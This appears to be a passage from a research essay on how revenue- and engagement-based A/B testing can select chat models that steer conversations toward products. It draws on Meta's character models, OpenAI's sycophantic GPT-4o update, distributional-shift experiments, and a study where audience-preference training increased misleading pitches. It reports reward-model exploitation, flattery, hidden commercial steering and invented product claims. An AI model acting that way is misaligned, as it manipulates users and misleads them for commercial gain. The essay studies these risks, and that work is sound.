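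This imaginary user sees far more ads than the average user. OpenAI earns an average of two cents per user per week, which at the example's three cents per ad would be about two ads every three weeks. The percentage gains are the same at either number of ads.

The 10% gain comes from redirecting 2% of the 40 weekly turns, or 0.8 turns, to subjects that carry ads. Making conversations longer without changing their subjects would take four extra turns a week to earn as much. An eligible turn is worth 1.5 cents here, any other turn is worth nothing, and the average is 0.3 cents. Moving one turn to a subject that carries ads therefore earns five times as much as adding one average turn.

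*Commercial steering* is behaviour by the answering model that makes later turns more likely to be about things users can buy. B's offers to compare tents are an example. If users accept one offer in five, and each acceptance adds one eligible turn, B would earn its extra 3% by ending three more replies in every hundred with an offer. The acceptance rate is a guess, but at that rate a small difference in writing could decide the test.

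### Behaviours that could raise each factor

The answering model can affect all five factors, though it has less influence over prices than over the number of turns.

| Factor | Behaviour that could raise it | When it helps the user | When it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Closing questions and suggested follow-ups | Asking how many people will sleep in the tent before recommending one | Holding back half of an answer so that the user has to ask for it |
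| Ad-eligible share | Mentioning product categories | Telling a first-time camper that the ground is cold and a sleeping mat is worth buying | Turning a question about back pain into a discussion of office chairs |
| Filled share | Asking about budget, place or brand, which gives the ad system more to match | Asking for a budget before recommending a laptop | Asking for a budget when the user wants to repair an old laptop |
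| Clicks per ad | Leaving a choice unsettled | Explaining that two tents are equally good | Withholding a clear recommendation |
| Price per click | Moving toward goods for which advertisers bid more | Mentioning insurance to someone planning a risky trip | Suggesting paid software when a free program would do |

One way to tell whether steering helps the user is to ask whether they would want the same behaviour from an assistant without ads. A launch rule based on revenue can't make this distinction, because a question about the user's budget can bring in the same money whether or not it is useful. Satisfaction ratings may catch some of the difference, but users who have never seen the shorter, complete answer have little to compare theirs with.

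A special case of steering is shortening talk about subjects where OpenAI bars ads. Suppose a version gives such curt replies about illness that the user drops four of the 32 ineligible turns. The eligible share rises from 20% to 22%, but the number of turns falls to 36 and revenue stays at $0.12. A launch rule based on revenue per user would favour the curt version only if people spent some of the freed time on subjects that carry ads. A rule based on revenue per turn would favour it even if they didn't.

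Routing rules can raise revenue too. A company could send shopping questions to its best model and other questions to a cheaper one, and people would learn to bring their shopping questions. Companies may also earn money from waiting time. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports that OpenAI is testing ads in the processing time between prompts. If that format spreads, a routing rule that sends more messages to a slower model will create more time to show ads, whatever the subject.

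Perplexity, an AI search company, sold a more direct form of steering called "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", in which the suggested next question was the advertisement. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes the product as reportedly phased out and as one of the few deployed examples of its kind. Selecting model versions by revenue could produce similar follow-up questions without a sponsor.

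### Why reading single answers would miss the effect

Someone checking whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers would naturally read those answers. In the camping case, version A might end its reply by wishing the user a good weekend, while version B offers to compare tents. Both replies would pass the check because neither favours a brand or contains a false statement.

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four levels: mentioning a product, framing information, redirecting what the user does next, and shaping preferences over time. Commercial steering belongs to the third level, for which they give this formula:

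P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | u, c′) × P(c′ | u, c)

Here x is the recommendation or choice of a particular product, u is the user's preferences, c is the present conversation, and the sum runs over every situation c′ that might come next. A model can raise the total by making questions about tents more common, even if it answers each one exactly as before and so leaves P(x | u, c′) unchanged. An answer can steer the conversation even if it is, as Qiu and Mei put it, "factually accurate, balanced, and unbiased".

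The change in any one reply can be tiny. Suppose that the next turn is eligible 5% of the time after an ineligible turn, and that the conversation moves to an ineligible subject 20% of the time after an eligible one. In the long run, 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) of all turns are eligible, which is the 20% in the first example. To reach 22%, the chance of moving to an eligible subject has to rise from 5% to 5.64%. That is one extra change of subject per 156 ineligible turns, or about one every five weeks for this user. Stretches of shopping talk that lasted 5.6 turns on average instead of five would also produce 22%, perhaps because the model took slightly longer to settle on a recommendation.

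A reviewer could read thousands of replies without identifying the ones that raised revenue, because the extra changes of subject look just like ordinary ones. The steering shows up in the mix of subjects across many whole conversations, so detecting it requires measures of topic drift.

Even a known shift is hard to classify as commercial influence, which Qiu and Mei define by comparison with what the model would have produced without the commercial intervention. For a model chosen by revenue, the natural comparison is the version the company would have released if revenue hadn't counted. If the launch rule was informal, perhaps nobody could identify that version.

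### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger and colleagues, whose learners began to cooperate once an outer loop copied the best of them, were studying what they call *auto-induced distributional shift*. This is the more general problem of an algorithm's outputs changing the inputs it later receives. A chat model's inputs are mostly what people write to it, so a model that gets more people talking about tents changes its own inputs.

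Such a shift can be desirable. A collision alarm, for example, is useful because the driver brakes and makes its prediction false. The shift becomes a problem when it improves a score in a way the designers didn't intend. If engineers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by making its readers more predictable instead of getting better at predicting.

In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if not. Scoring each action only by its immediate result tends to hide incentives whose benefit comes later. A reward model that scores one reply at a time hides the incentive for commercial steering in the same way, because the score leaves out the later conversation about tents.

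One experiment shows this with a prediction task. At each step, a learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for the current step is zero for each. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step, which makes it trivial to predict. The high guess therefore worsens the current score and improves the next one. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this, but those trained with the outer loop and a large population often did.

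The outer loop works partly by measuring results over a longer period than the training algorithm does. But Krueger and colleagues saw the effect even when the loop measured only a single step, and they suggest a second mechanism. In the cooperation game, a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so it is already receiving the benefit when the loop measures its results.

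Both mechanisms have counterparts in an A/B test. The test in the camping case adds up revenue over two weeks, so B gets credit for every tent conversation its offers started. Counting only the last day's revenue wouldn't remove this advantage, because B would have spent the previous 13 days influencing its users' habits and ongoing conversations.

The toy news recommender in the same paper made readers more interested in whatever topic it put at the top. It also changed who visited, because the kinds of reader who liked the top articles came back more often and others came back less. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with an outer loop that copied between them every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. The outer loop also made the recommenders more accurate. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with the outer loop changed their readers more than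 those trained without it only when accuracy was above 60%. Among weaker recommenders, those trained with it changed their readers less.

If a version of a chat model bores students and pleases shoppers, some students will leave, as uninterested readers do, but revenue per assigned user will barely fall because the students brought in little of it. The main protection would be a guardrail metric that tracks returning users.

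Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so if a learner gave up score now to improve its environment, the next learner there got the benefit. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level without an outer loop, with some exceptions in small populations. A chat company could do the equivalent by assigning each message to A or B at random. A would then answer, and get credit for, about half of the tent questions that B's offers prompted. However, context swapping worked poorly in the news recommender, the experiment most like a real product.

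The researchers designed all of these environments to make readers' interest in the top topic rise, so the experiments don't show how easily a chat model changes what people want to discuss. Later research on language models makes some influence plausible. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which biased models and writing assistants shifted users' opinions, and others in which conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But they also say there is limited direct evidence that deployed products shape users' preferences for commercial reasons.

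### How much the subject matters to revenue

The reward for steering depends on how much more one subject earns than another. The largest difference comes from OpenAI's ban on ads near sensitive subjects. A turn about depression earns nothing directly, while a turn about running shoes may earn a click. OpenAI also lets some advertisers list phrases they don't want their ads to appear near. According to Digiday's *As OpenAI’s ChatGPT ad delivery improves*, the system filters out sensitive conversations first, then checks whether an ad is relevant, and only then considers the auction. These rules protect users from ads at bad moments, but they also mean a version can earn revenue by moving a conversation from a barred subject to a permitted one.

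Ad rates also differ among the subjects where ads are permitted. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) also reports that ads were becoming more common in retail conversations among American desktop users. If the typical subject had a much lower ad rate than gaming, a version would earn much more by moving conversations toward games.

In March 2026, most people who could see ads still saw none on a given day. A spokesperson told Reuters that about 85% of users were eligible but fewer than 20% saw an ad daily (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). The spokesperson presented this gap as considerable room to earn more from existing users. These figures are shares of users, so they can't be used in the formula as shares of turns.

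The low daily figure also doesn't prove that commercial conversations are rare, because OpenAI was limiting the supply of ads. One advertiser spent only $2,500 of a $250,000 commitment in four weeks, according to Digiday. By May, several advertising executives were seeing more ads, and they described users getting one ad with an answer and another after a follow-up question. Under that pattern, ending an answer with a question raises revenue if it prompts the user to follow up.

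In Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*, Asad Awan acknowledged that advertisers want to know whether ChatGPT gets enough recognizably commercial queries to sustain a meaningful ad business. He gave no figure, and the 20% in the worked example is an assumption. If the true share is smaller, steering raises revenue by a larger percentage. For example, if only 5% of turns were eligible for ads, steering another two turns in a hundred to eligible topics would raise revenue by 40%.

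The number of turns may be harder to raise. Daily time per active ChatGPT user fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between 2 March and 11 May 2026, according to Apptopia data in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. The data show no direct link with ads, but they are some evidence that ChatGPT's releases in that period weren't making people stay longer.

A version's revenue also depends disproportionately on the people who see the most ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an August audit in which researchers created 91 simulated accounts. Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to get ads, and the ads were mainly for consumer goods. If real users show the same pattern, a revenue test gives extra weight to how a version behaves with lower-income users.

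### Ads in unrelated conversations

Steering a conversation toward products raises revenue only if ads need such a conversation to earn money, and often they don't. A personalized ad based on a chat about hiking can appear in a later chat about a work email. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* points out that a chatbot can choose ads for a noncommercial conversation using advertisers' data about what people do elsewhere, much as social media companies do. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that 14.35% of ChatGPT ads had no topical connection to the prompt. In some categories, including "Relationships" and "News & Politics", the share was above 50%. Since ads evidently appeared in conversations classified under politics, either OpenAI's filter missed some of them or the category is broader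 than OpenAI's ban on ads in political conversations.

Suppose the 32 non-commercial turns in the worked example can also carry ads, and each earns a fraction w of what a commercial turn earns. The table shows how this affects the incentive by comparing the gain from turning 0.8 of them into commercial turns with the gain from adding two turns with the usual mix of subjects.

| Value of a non-commercial turn (w) | Gain from steering 0.8 turns | Gain from two more turns |
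|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 3.8% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% |

Better ad personalization therefore weakens the reward for steering conversations toward shopping, but not the reward for longer use. If ads worked equally well in every conversation, a launch rule based on revenue would favour versions that kept people chatting longer, whatever the topic.

The true value of w is probably well below 1 for now. About 86% of the ads in MediaPost's figures had some connection to the prompt, which suggests that the ad system still depends heavily on the subject. OpenAI also earns nothing on click billing unless someone clicks, which is why Awan told Digiday that showing an irrelevant ad is "our risk to take". An unrelated ad therefore raises w only to the extent that people click on it.

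### What Microsoft optimized in Copilot

A company can earn more by improving its ad system alone. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects ads for Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant. In a 20-day live test, the system raised revenue per mille (per thousand) by 22% and ad coverage by 74%.

The system takes the user's message, the earlier conversation and Copilot's reply as inputs. The Opportunity Gate decides whether an ad is suitable. If it is, an orchestrator writes search queries, calls tools that retrieve and rank ads, and picks three. A separate evaluator scores the selections offline. Microsoft trained the gate, the orchestrator, the evaluator's relevance model and one of the ranking tools, but not the answering model, and the paper reports no change to how Copilot writes. The paper is therefore evidence of revenue-measured testing of the ad system,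 but not that Microsoft selects answering models by revenue.

The orchestrator was trained to choose three relevant and varied ads, and revenue was not part of its reward. Revenue was reported only as a live-test result. The paper gives no satisfaction or return figures from that test, and it doesn't specify what the thousand in "revenue per mille" counts. Assuming people used Copilot as much as before, total ad revenue more than doubled if the thousand counts ads shown (1.22 × 1.74 = 2.12). If it counts turns, total revenue rose by 22% and the average ad earned about 30% less.

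Microsoft trained the gate to be cautious about showing ads. The training started from 30,000 human-labelled conversations and penalized an unwanted ad twice as heavily as a missed opportunity. When a user asks which shade of concealer would suit them, the trained gate shows no ad, because Copilot can answer the question itself. A GPT-5 model that Microsoft prompted to make the same decision would have shown one.

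But the gate's decision depends partly on what the answering model has written. Zuo and colleagues state that the gate opens for purchase planning or for "concrete options surfaced by the assistant response". All else equal, a version of Copilot that named more products would probably get more ads. Naming options is not always enough, though. In one example Copilot recommended specific campgrounds, but the human label was still not to show an ad because the user was looking for information.

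In another of the paper's examples, a user asks Copilot to compare two 2026 cars, a Honda Pilot and a Toyota Grand Highlander. Copilot compares them and offers to break the comparison down by family use and towing. When the user accepts, Copilot writes a second reply and the orchestrator searches for ads for both cars. The offer was helpful and there is no sign that anyone chose it for revenue, but it led to another turn on which Microsoft could earn money.

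A 74% rise in coverage is far larger than the 10% gain from steering in the worked example, so a company with a young ad business has good reason to improve its ad system first. But filling every eligible turn with one ad can only double the example user's revenue, to $0.24 a week. OpenAI's target for 2030 is well above that. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reports that the projection assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, which works out to about $0.70 per user per week, or roughly 35 times the present average.

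## Chat models chosen by live engagement tests

Companies have already used live tests of *engagement*, meaning how often and how much people use an assistant, to choose chat models. The two best-documented cases are a series of models that Meta built for its social apps and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. Both companies assigned users to different versions, compared what the users did, and let the results influence which model they released to the public. Neither company is known to have used ad revenue in these choices.

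### Fifteen versions of Meta's character model

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. CharacterFlywheel (Nie et al., March 2026) describes 15 versions of the model that plays these characters. Engineers developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024, relying mainly on comparisons by human raters. Raters preferred version 7 (V7) to OpenAI's GPT-4o 46% of the time, up from 37% for V3. Meta had developed eight more versions by April 2025, and it tested these on live users.

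A typical test lasted seven days and gave 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one. Meta compared the two groups on two measures:

breadth = average share of periods in which a user engaged

depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at all

If the periods are days, as seems likely, someone who chats on three days out of seven contributes 3/7 to breadth. The paper's definition of depth leaves out what is being added up, which could be messages or minutes.

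Depth counts only people who engage, so a version can raise it by driving light users away. Suppose 50 people send 40 messages each and another 50 send four each, so depth is 22 messages. If a new version loses half of the light users, depth rises to 28, although total messages fall by about 5%. Breadth would fall too, so it makes sense to report both measures.

Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the launch gained on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The table gives the results that the paper's text ties to a particular version or change.

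| Version or change | Compared with | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V9, which could draw images on request | Text-only model | +1.7% | Not given |
| V10, which could also add images unasked, with other changes | V9 | +2.1% | Not given |
| V11 | Model then in use | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| V12 | Model then in use | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V14 | Model then in use | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| Training with GRPO | Training with online DPO | +1.52% | Not given |
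| Training on prompts from the newest model's traffic | Prompts from older models' traffic | +1.6% | +10.6% |

Overall engagement with the characters also rose over these months, but Nie and colleagues caution that model updates don't account for all of that growth.

### What Meta trained and what it selected

Most of the gains probably came from training. Engineers trained a reward model on annotators' judgments of which of two replies was more engaging. They also trained smaller models to predict what real users would do, such as reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. For fine-tuning, they generated several replies to a message from a real conversation and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold, and then they used reinforcement learning. Engagement was a training goal at Meta from the start, whereas in the camping case revenue affected only the launch decision.

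Engineers also selected each release from several trained candidates, using offline evaluations that included the reward models' scores. They used live tests to choose parts of the training recipe.

The clearest example is the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. Online DPO learns from pairs of replies, one better and one worse, while GRPO compares each reply with the others in a group written for the same message. Meta trained one model with each algorithm, from the same checkpoint and data, and tested both on live users. The GRPO model had 1.52% more breadth, and Meta switched to GRPO because it did better in such tests. The test helped determine how Meta trained its later models, but it didn't introduce a new goal, since both models already learned from engagement-based rewards.

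The images are a less clear case. V9 drew a picture when a user asked for one, and V10 could also add one without being asked. Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of engagement in V10, but V10 included other changes, so its 2.1% gain can't all be credited to the images. As with model B's offers to compare tents, the model adds something unrequested and people use the product more. But Meta's engineers designed the image feature to increase use, whereas B's offers arose by chance.

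It is also unclear how often a live test stopped a release. The paper lists V12 among the models Meta deployed, even though V12 had a poor result, so some tests may have been checks on releases already under way. The paper's account of the launches also doesn't include the number of candidates that lost, which the selection formula needs to estimate how much of the gain came from choosing among versions.

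Nie and colleagues describe a training process that starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose Meta model, rather than from the previous character model. Habits can therefore pass from one version to the next only through data, reward models and recipes. In a live test, a model trained on prompts from conversations with the newest model had 10.6% more depth than one trained on prompts from conversations with older versions.

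Emojis also spread through the data. In one experiment, engineers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues explain that a language model imitates the style of earlier turns in a conversation, and many of those turns in the training prompts contained emojis. A company could therefore find no preference for a habit in its reward model and still pass the habit on by training on its logs.

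### Which changes the study can attribute to selection

The models changed in many ways besides engagement. Between V1 and V15, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, a relative increase of 33.2%. The share of preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. The share of replies containing emojis varied most, with a relative change of 238.5% and a spike at V11 and V12.

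Other changes were good for users. False refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request, fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic. In chats where testers mildly provoked the model to break character, violations of the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8. On a broader test set, they fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

V7 was worse at mathematics and programming than the Llama model it started from. Scores fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The drop was smaller on GSM8K, which has easier school mathematics, from 95.1% to 92.3%.

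Live selection can't explain much of the decline on MATH and MBPP. Engineers finished V7 before the public launch, and by then Meta had run only small live tests on V2, V3 and V4. Fine-tuning a general model for social chat is a more likely cause. Annotators also marked false refusals throughout the project and rewrote replies that broke character, which directly explains the improvements in refusals and instruction-following.

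Positive sentiment is harder to explain. Annotators may have preferred cheerful replies and so trained the reward model to favour them, cheerful versions may have done better with live users, or both. To separate these explanations, Meta would have needed a second line of models, trained the same way but released without looking at engagement. The paper describes no such comparison and doesn't report sentiment or emoji counts separately for the GRPO and online DPO models.

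The study therefore supports the narrow claim that Meta changed at least one part of its recipe because of a live engagement test. Randomized comparisons measured the effects of that change and a few others. The study doesn't show that selection caused any of the changes in tone, honesty or ability.

The emoji spike is still a warning against relying on live tests to catch bad habits. V11 and V12 were both part of the spike, but V11 gained 18.2% in depth while V12 lost 2.9%. Engagement alone would have given engineers no reason to object to the emojis in V11. They noticed the problem through both the emoji count and V12's weak engagement, then reduced emoji use in V13 to V15 by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data.

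### Why version 12 failed

Before users got V12, the reward model scored its replies above the previous model's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, while successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, V12's win rate was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model overrated. This is the stronger form of Goodhart's law that Gao and colleagues produced in the laboratory.

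Meta's reward models were vulnerable because they were reliable only near their training data. On interactive chats collected later, they matched annotators' choices 50–55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After engineers added the new chats to the training data, accuracy on those chats rose to 63–67%.

Meta then decided that a new version's win rate should stay below 65%, with 60% as the ideal. This is a small step by the standard of best-of-n sampling. If the old model wrote two replies and the reward model picked one, the chosen reply would beat a new reply from the old model two thirds of the time. The ceiling limits how much a single version can change the model, but a dozen versions that each won 60% of comparisons could change it a lot in total.

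The live test exposed V12's weakness because it measured whether people came back and how much they used the product, while the reward model estimated which reply annotators would find more engaging. A test offers much less protection if it overlooks the same problems as the reward.

### How OpenAI came to release a sycophantic GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's longer post-mortem, its April 2025 update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI then compared versions in A/B tests using thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattering replies a thumbs-up, this reward produces more flattery, and the more flattering version also scores higher in a test based on the same ratings.

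Meta's engineers had found a similar flaw in their data. Users tended to give a thumbs-up near the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues judged such models unsuitable as a direct goal for reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank replies for fine-tuning data.

OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings were only part of the cause. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A company that tests changes one at a time can therefore approve each one and still end up with a bad combination.

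The offline evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The main warning was the expert testers' unease, which OpenAI overrode. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving acceptably, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

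For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report details of the choice between versions that the post-mortems leave out. Engineers had built many candidates with slightly different recipes, and evaluations of intelligence and safety narrowed these to a handful for live testing. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

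Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and flattered users too much. The reporters wrote that "performance metrics won out over vibes." OpenAI also acknowledged in its post-mortem that favourable user data outweighed the testers' concerns. The post-mortem mentions usage patterns only in general terms, so the claim about daily returns rests on the employees' accounts.

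HH is the best-documented case of a company choosing a major assistant's model partly by how often people returned. Engineers had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, which made the model sycophantic, and the live test did not eliminate it. Neither OpenAI nor the Times published results for the other candidates, so it is unknown whether HH was the most sycophantic. If all the candidates flattered users about equally, training caused nearly all of the problem, but if HH won because it flattered users more, OpenAI also unintentionally selected for sycophancy.

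The rollback didn't completely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from March, but Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. An unwanted trait can survive this way when it arrives with something the company values. Biologists call the equivalent process in evolution genetic hitchhiking.

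### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI wrote in its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer post-mortem, published days later, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It would also treat problems of behaviour, including deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results looked good and the only contrary evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteers could try a model before launch.

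These changes to the launch rule are substantial, because a favourable live test is no longer supposed to be enough to launch a model. But a behaviour can block a release only if someone notices it, and OpenAI's list of behaviours did not include commercial steering.

The pressure to increase use continued. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, and many users complained that it was cold. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the reporters that the company looks at whether users return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

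A Wall Street Journal article from December 2025, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces the role of user feedback to the original GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained it partly on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily on these comparisons improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI entered anonymously on LM Arena, the public leaderboard also known as Chatbot Arena, did far better than expected. Someone who worked on the model called its effect on daily users a "wow" bump.

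Because of that success, OpenAI's engineers kept using the same signals for later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on them too heavily could make the model unsafe. Later models inherited the method that had made GPT-4o popular because it became part of the normal training recipe.

In an internal memo that month, Altman put "better use of user signals" at the top of his priorities for ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review. A growth target gives managers a reason to prefer a more engaging model, but neither article reports that OpenAI chose a particular model after HH because of daily use.

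OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests from users who were attached to it. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which it estimated to be roughly 100,000 people. The retirement shows that OpenAI will remove a model over such protests, but because so few people used it, the decision is weak evidence of how much engagement the company would give up for safety.

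### Measures of engagement can favour different models

Earlier experiments at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, show how much depends on the choice of measure. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a small language model write four replies to each message. A reward model trained on past users' behaviour then picked the one to send, a form of best-of-n sampling with live engagement as the goal. This lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

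In one 30-day test, the researchers compared three reward models, each trained to predict a different event, with a version without a reward model. The table gives the resulting changes in conversation length and in the share of new users who were active on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
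| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three versions, the one that lengthened conversations most retained the fewest users. A company would have launched that version if it chose by conversation length, but the version trained on both events if it chose by retention. The retention gains also kept growing through day 30, so a seven-day test like Meta's could miss part of such an effect.

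Irvine and colleagues also added delays to the chatbot's responses. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. If ChatGPT users react similarly, a slower model would give OpenAI more time to show ads during each wait, but there would be fewer turns per conversation.

On some measures, less activity counts as success. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese content platform. The assistant's training reward multiplies a score for usefulness by a score for basic requirements such as factual accuracy. The requirements score is roughly a geometric mean, so one bad result lowers the whole reward. With four requirements, three perfect scores and one of 0.1 give 0.1^(1/4), or 0.56, which cuts the reward by almost half, while an ordinary average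 would give 0.78.

In a live test, the new model reduced the rate at which users searched again by 2.81% and raised a measure called "valid consumption" by 1.03%. Wu and colleagues treat fewer repeat searches as a sign that people found what they wanted. A company that counted every search as engagement would have recorded the drop as a loss, and a company that showed an ad beside each search might have done the same.

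### From engagement to ad revenue

The step from engagement to ad revenue is an inference. ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI chose HH, so its tests can't have measured ad revenue. Nie and colleagues report engagement at Meta but not revenue from the conversations.

The mechanism carries over fairly well to revenue-measured tests, because an A/B system that tracks how many users return each day could also track ad revenue. The HH episode also shows that managers may trust such numbers over the judgment of people who have talked to the model.

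Engagement tests would select more strongly than revenue tests, and smaller companies could run them, because engagement is much easier to measure. Breadth lies between 0 and 1 for every user, so it varies much less than ad revenue. If its standard deviation is about equal to its mean, the sizing rule gives 160,000 users per group to detect a 1% lift, compared with 16 million for revenue. In the earlier example with a million users per version, the reliability would be above 0.99 for breadth, compared with 0.71 for revenue.

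Engagement and revenue could also move in opposite directions. The example user with 40 turns a week has eight turns that can carry ads, worth $0.12. Suppose a more engaging version adds eight turns, a 20% increase. If the new turns cover the usual mix of subjects, revenue also rises by 20%, to $0.144. If they are all about personal troubles, where OpenAI bars ads, revenue stays at $0.12. If a personal turn also replaces one shopping turn, revenue falls by 12.5%, to $0.105.

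HH may have been closer to the last two cases, since the sycophantic update validated people's doubts and anger, subjects that often don't suit ads. A launch rule based on ad revenue might have favored HH less than the rule based on daily returns did. But people who come back every day also give the ad system more chances to show ads and more information for choosing them. We can't tell which effect would be larger without revenue figures for a similar model.

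Meta uses conversations with its assistant to personalize ads in its other apps, so a longer conversation can be valuable to the company even if products never come up. But the character tests ended months before Meta announced that practice.

People would also take longer to notice a problem caused by selecting for ad revenue than one caused by selecting for engagement. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because users posted examples of absurd flattery and complained loudly. Users would have little to post about a version that earned more by suggesting slightly more products.

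## Controlled experiments on commercial pressure in language models

Meta and OpenAI trained their chat models partly on engagement and then selected among them partly by engagement, so neither case shows the effect of selection alone. Experiments can hold more constant. Some researchers have trained a model on an audience's choices and then looked for side effects. Others have told a model to favour sponsors, then measured how it treated customers or how many customers followed its advice.

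### Training a model on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three competitive tasks: writing sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for an electronics product from its Amazon description. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty customers with different biographies, who each read both pitches and picked one. The researchers fine-tuned the model only on the pitch that most customers preferred. They did the same with candidates' biographies for the election task and news articles for the social media task. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

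The method selects the winning message and trains the model only to make that message more likely. The training objective contains no term for honesty or deception, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of the two messages.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. Human annotators agreed with 88 of 100 verdicts. The table gives the results for the simpler method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the audience's choices.

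| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

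In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a sports watch case without mentioning the case's material. After training with text feedback, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone.

The sales results are weaker than they first appear. Among 1,024 pitches, the number of misleading ones rose from about 9 to 15 for Qwen and from about 23 to 25 for Llama. With counts this low, chance alone would typically move the difference by five to seven pitches. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gained Llama 6.3 points against its untrained version raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the method that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points.

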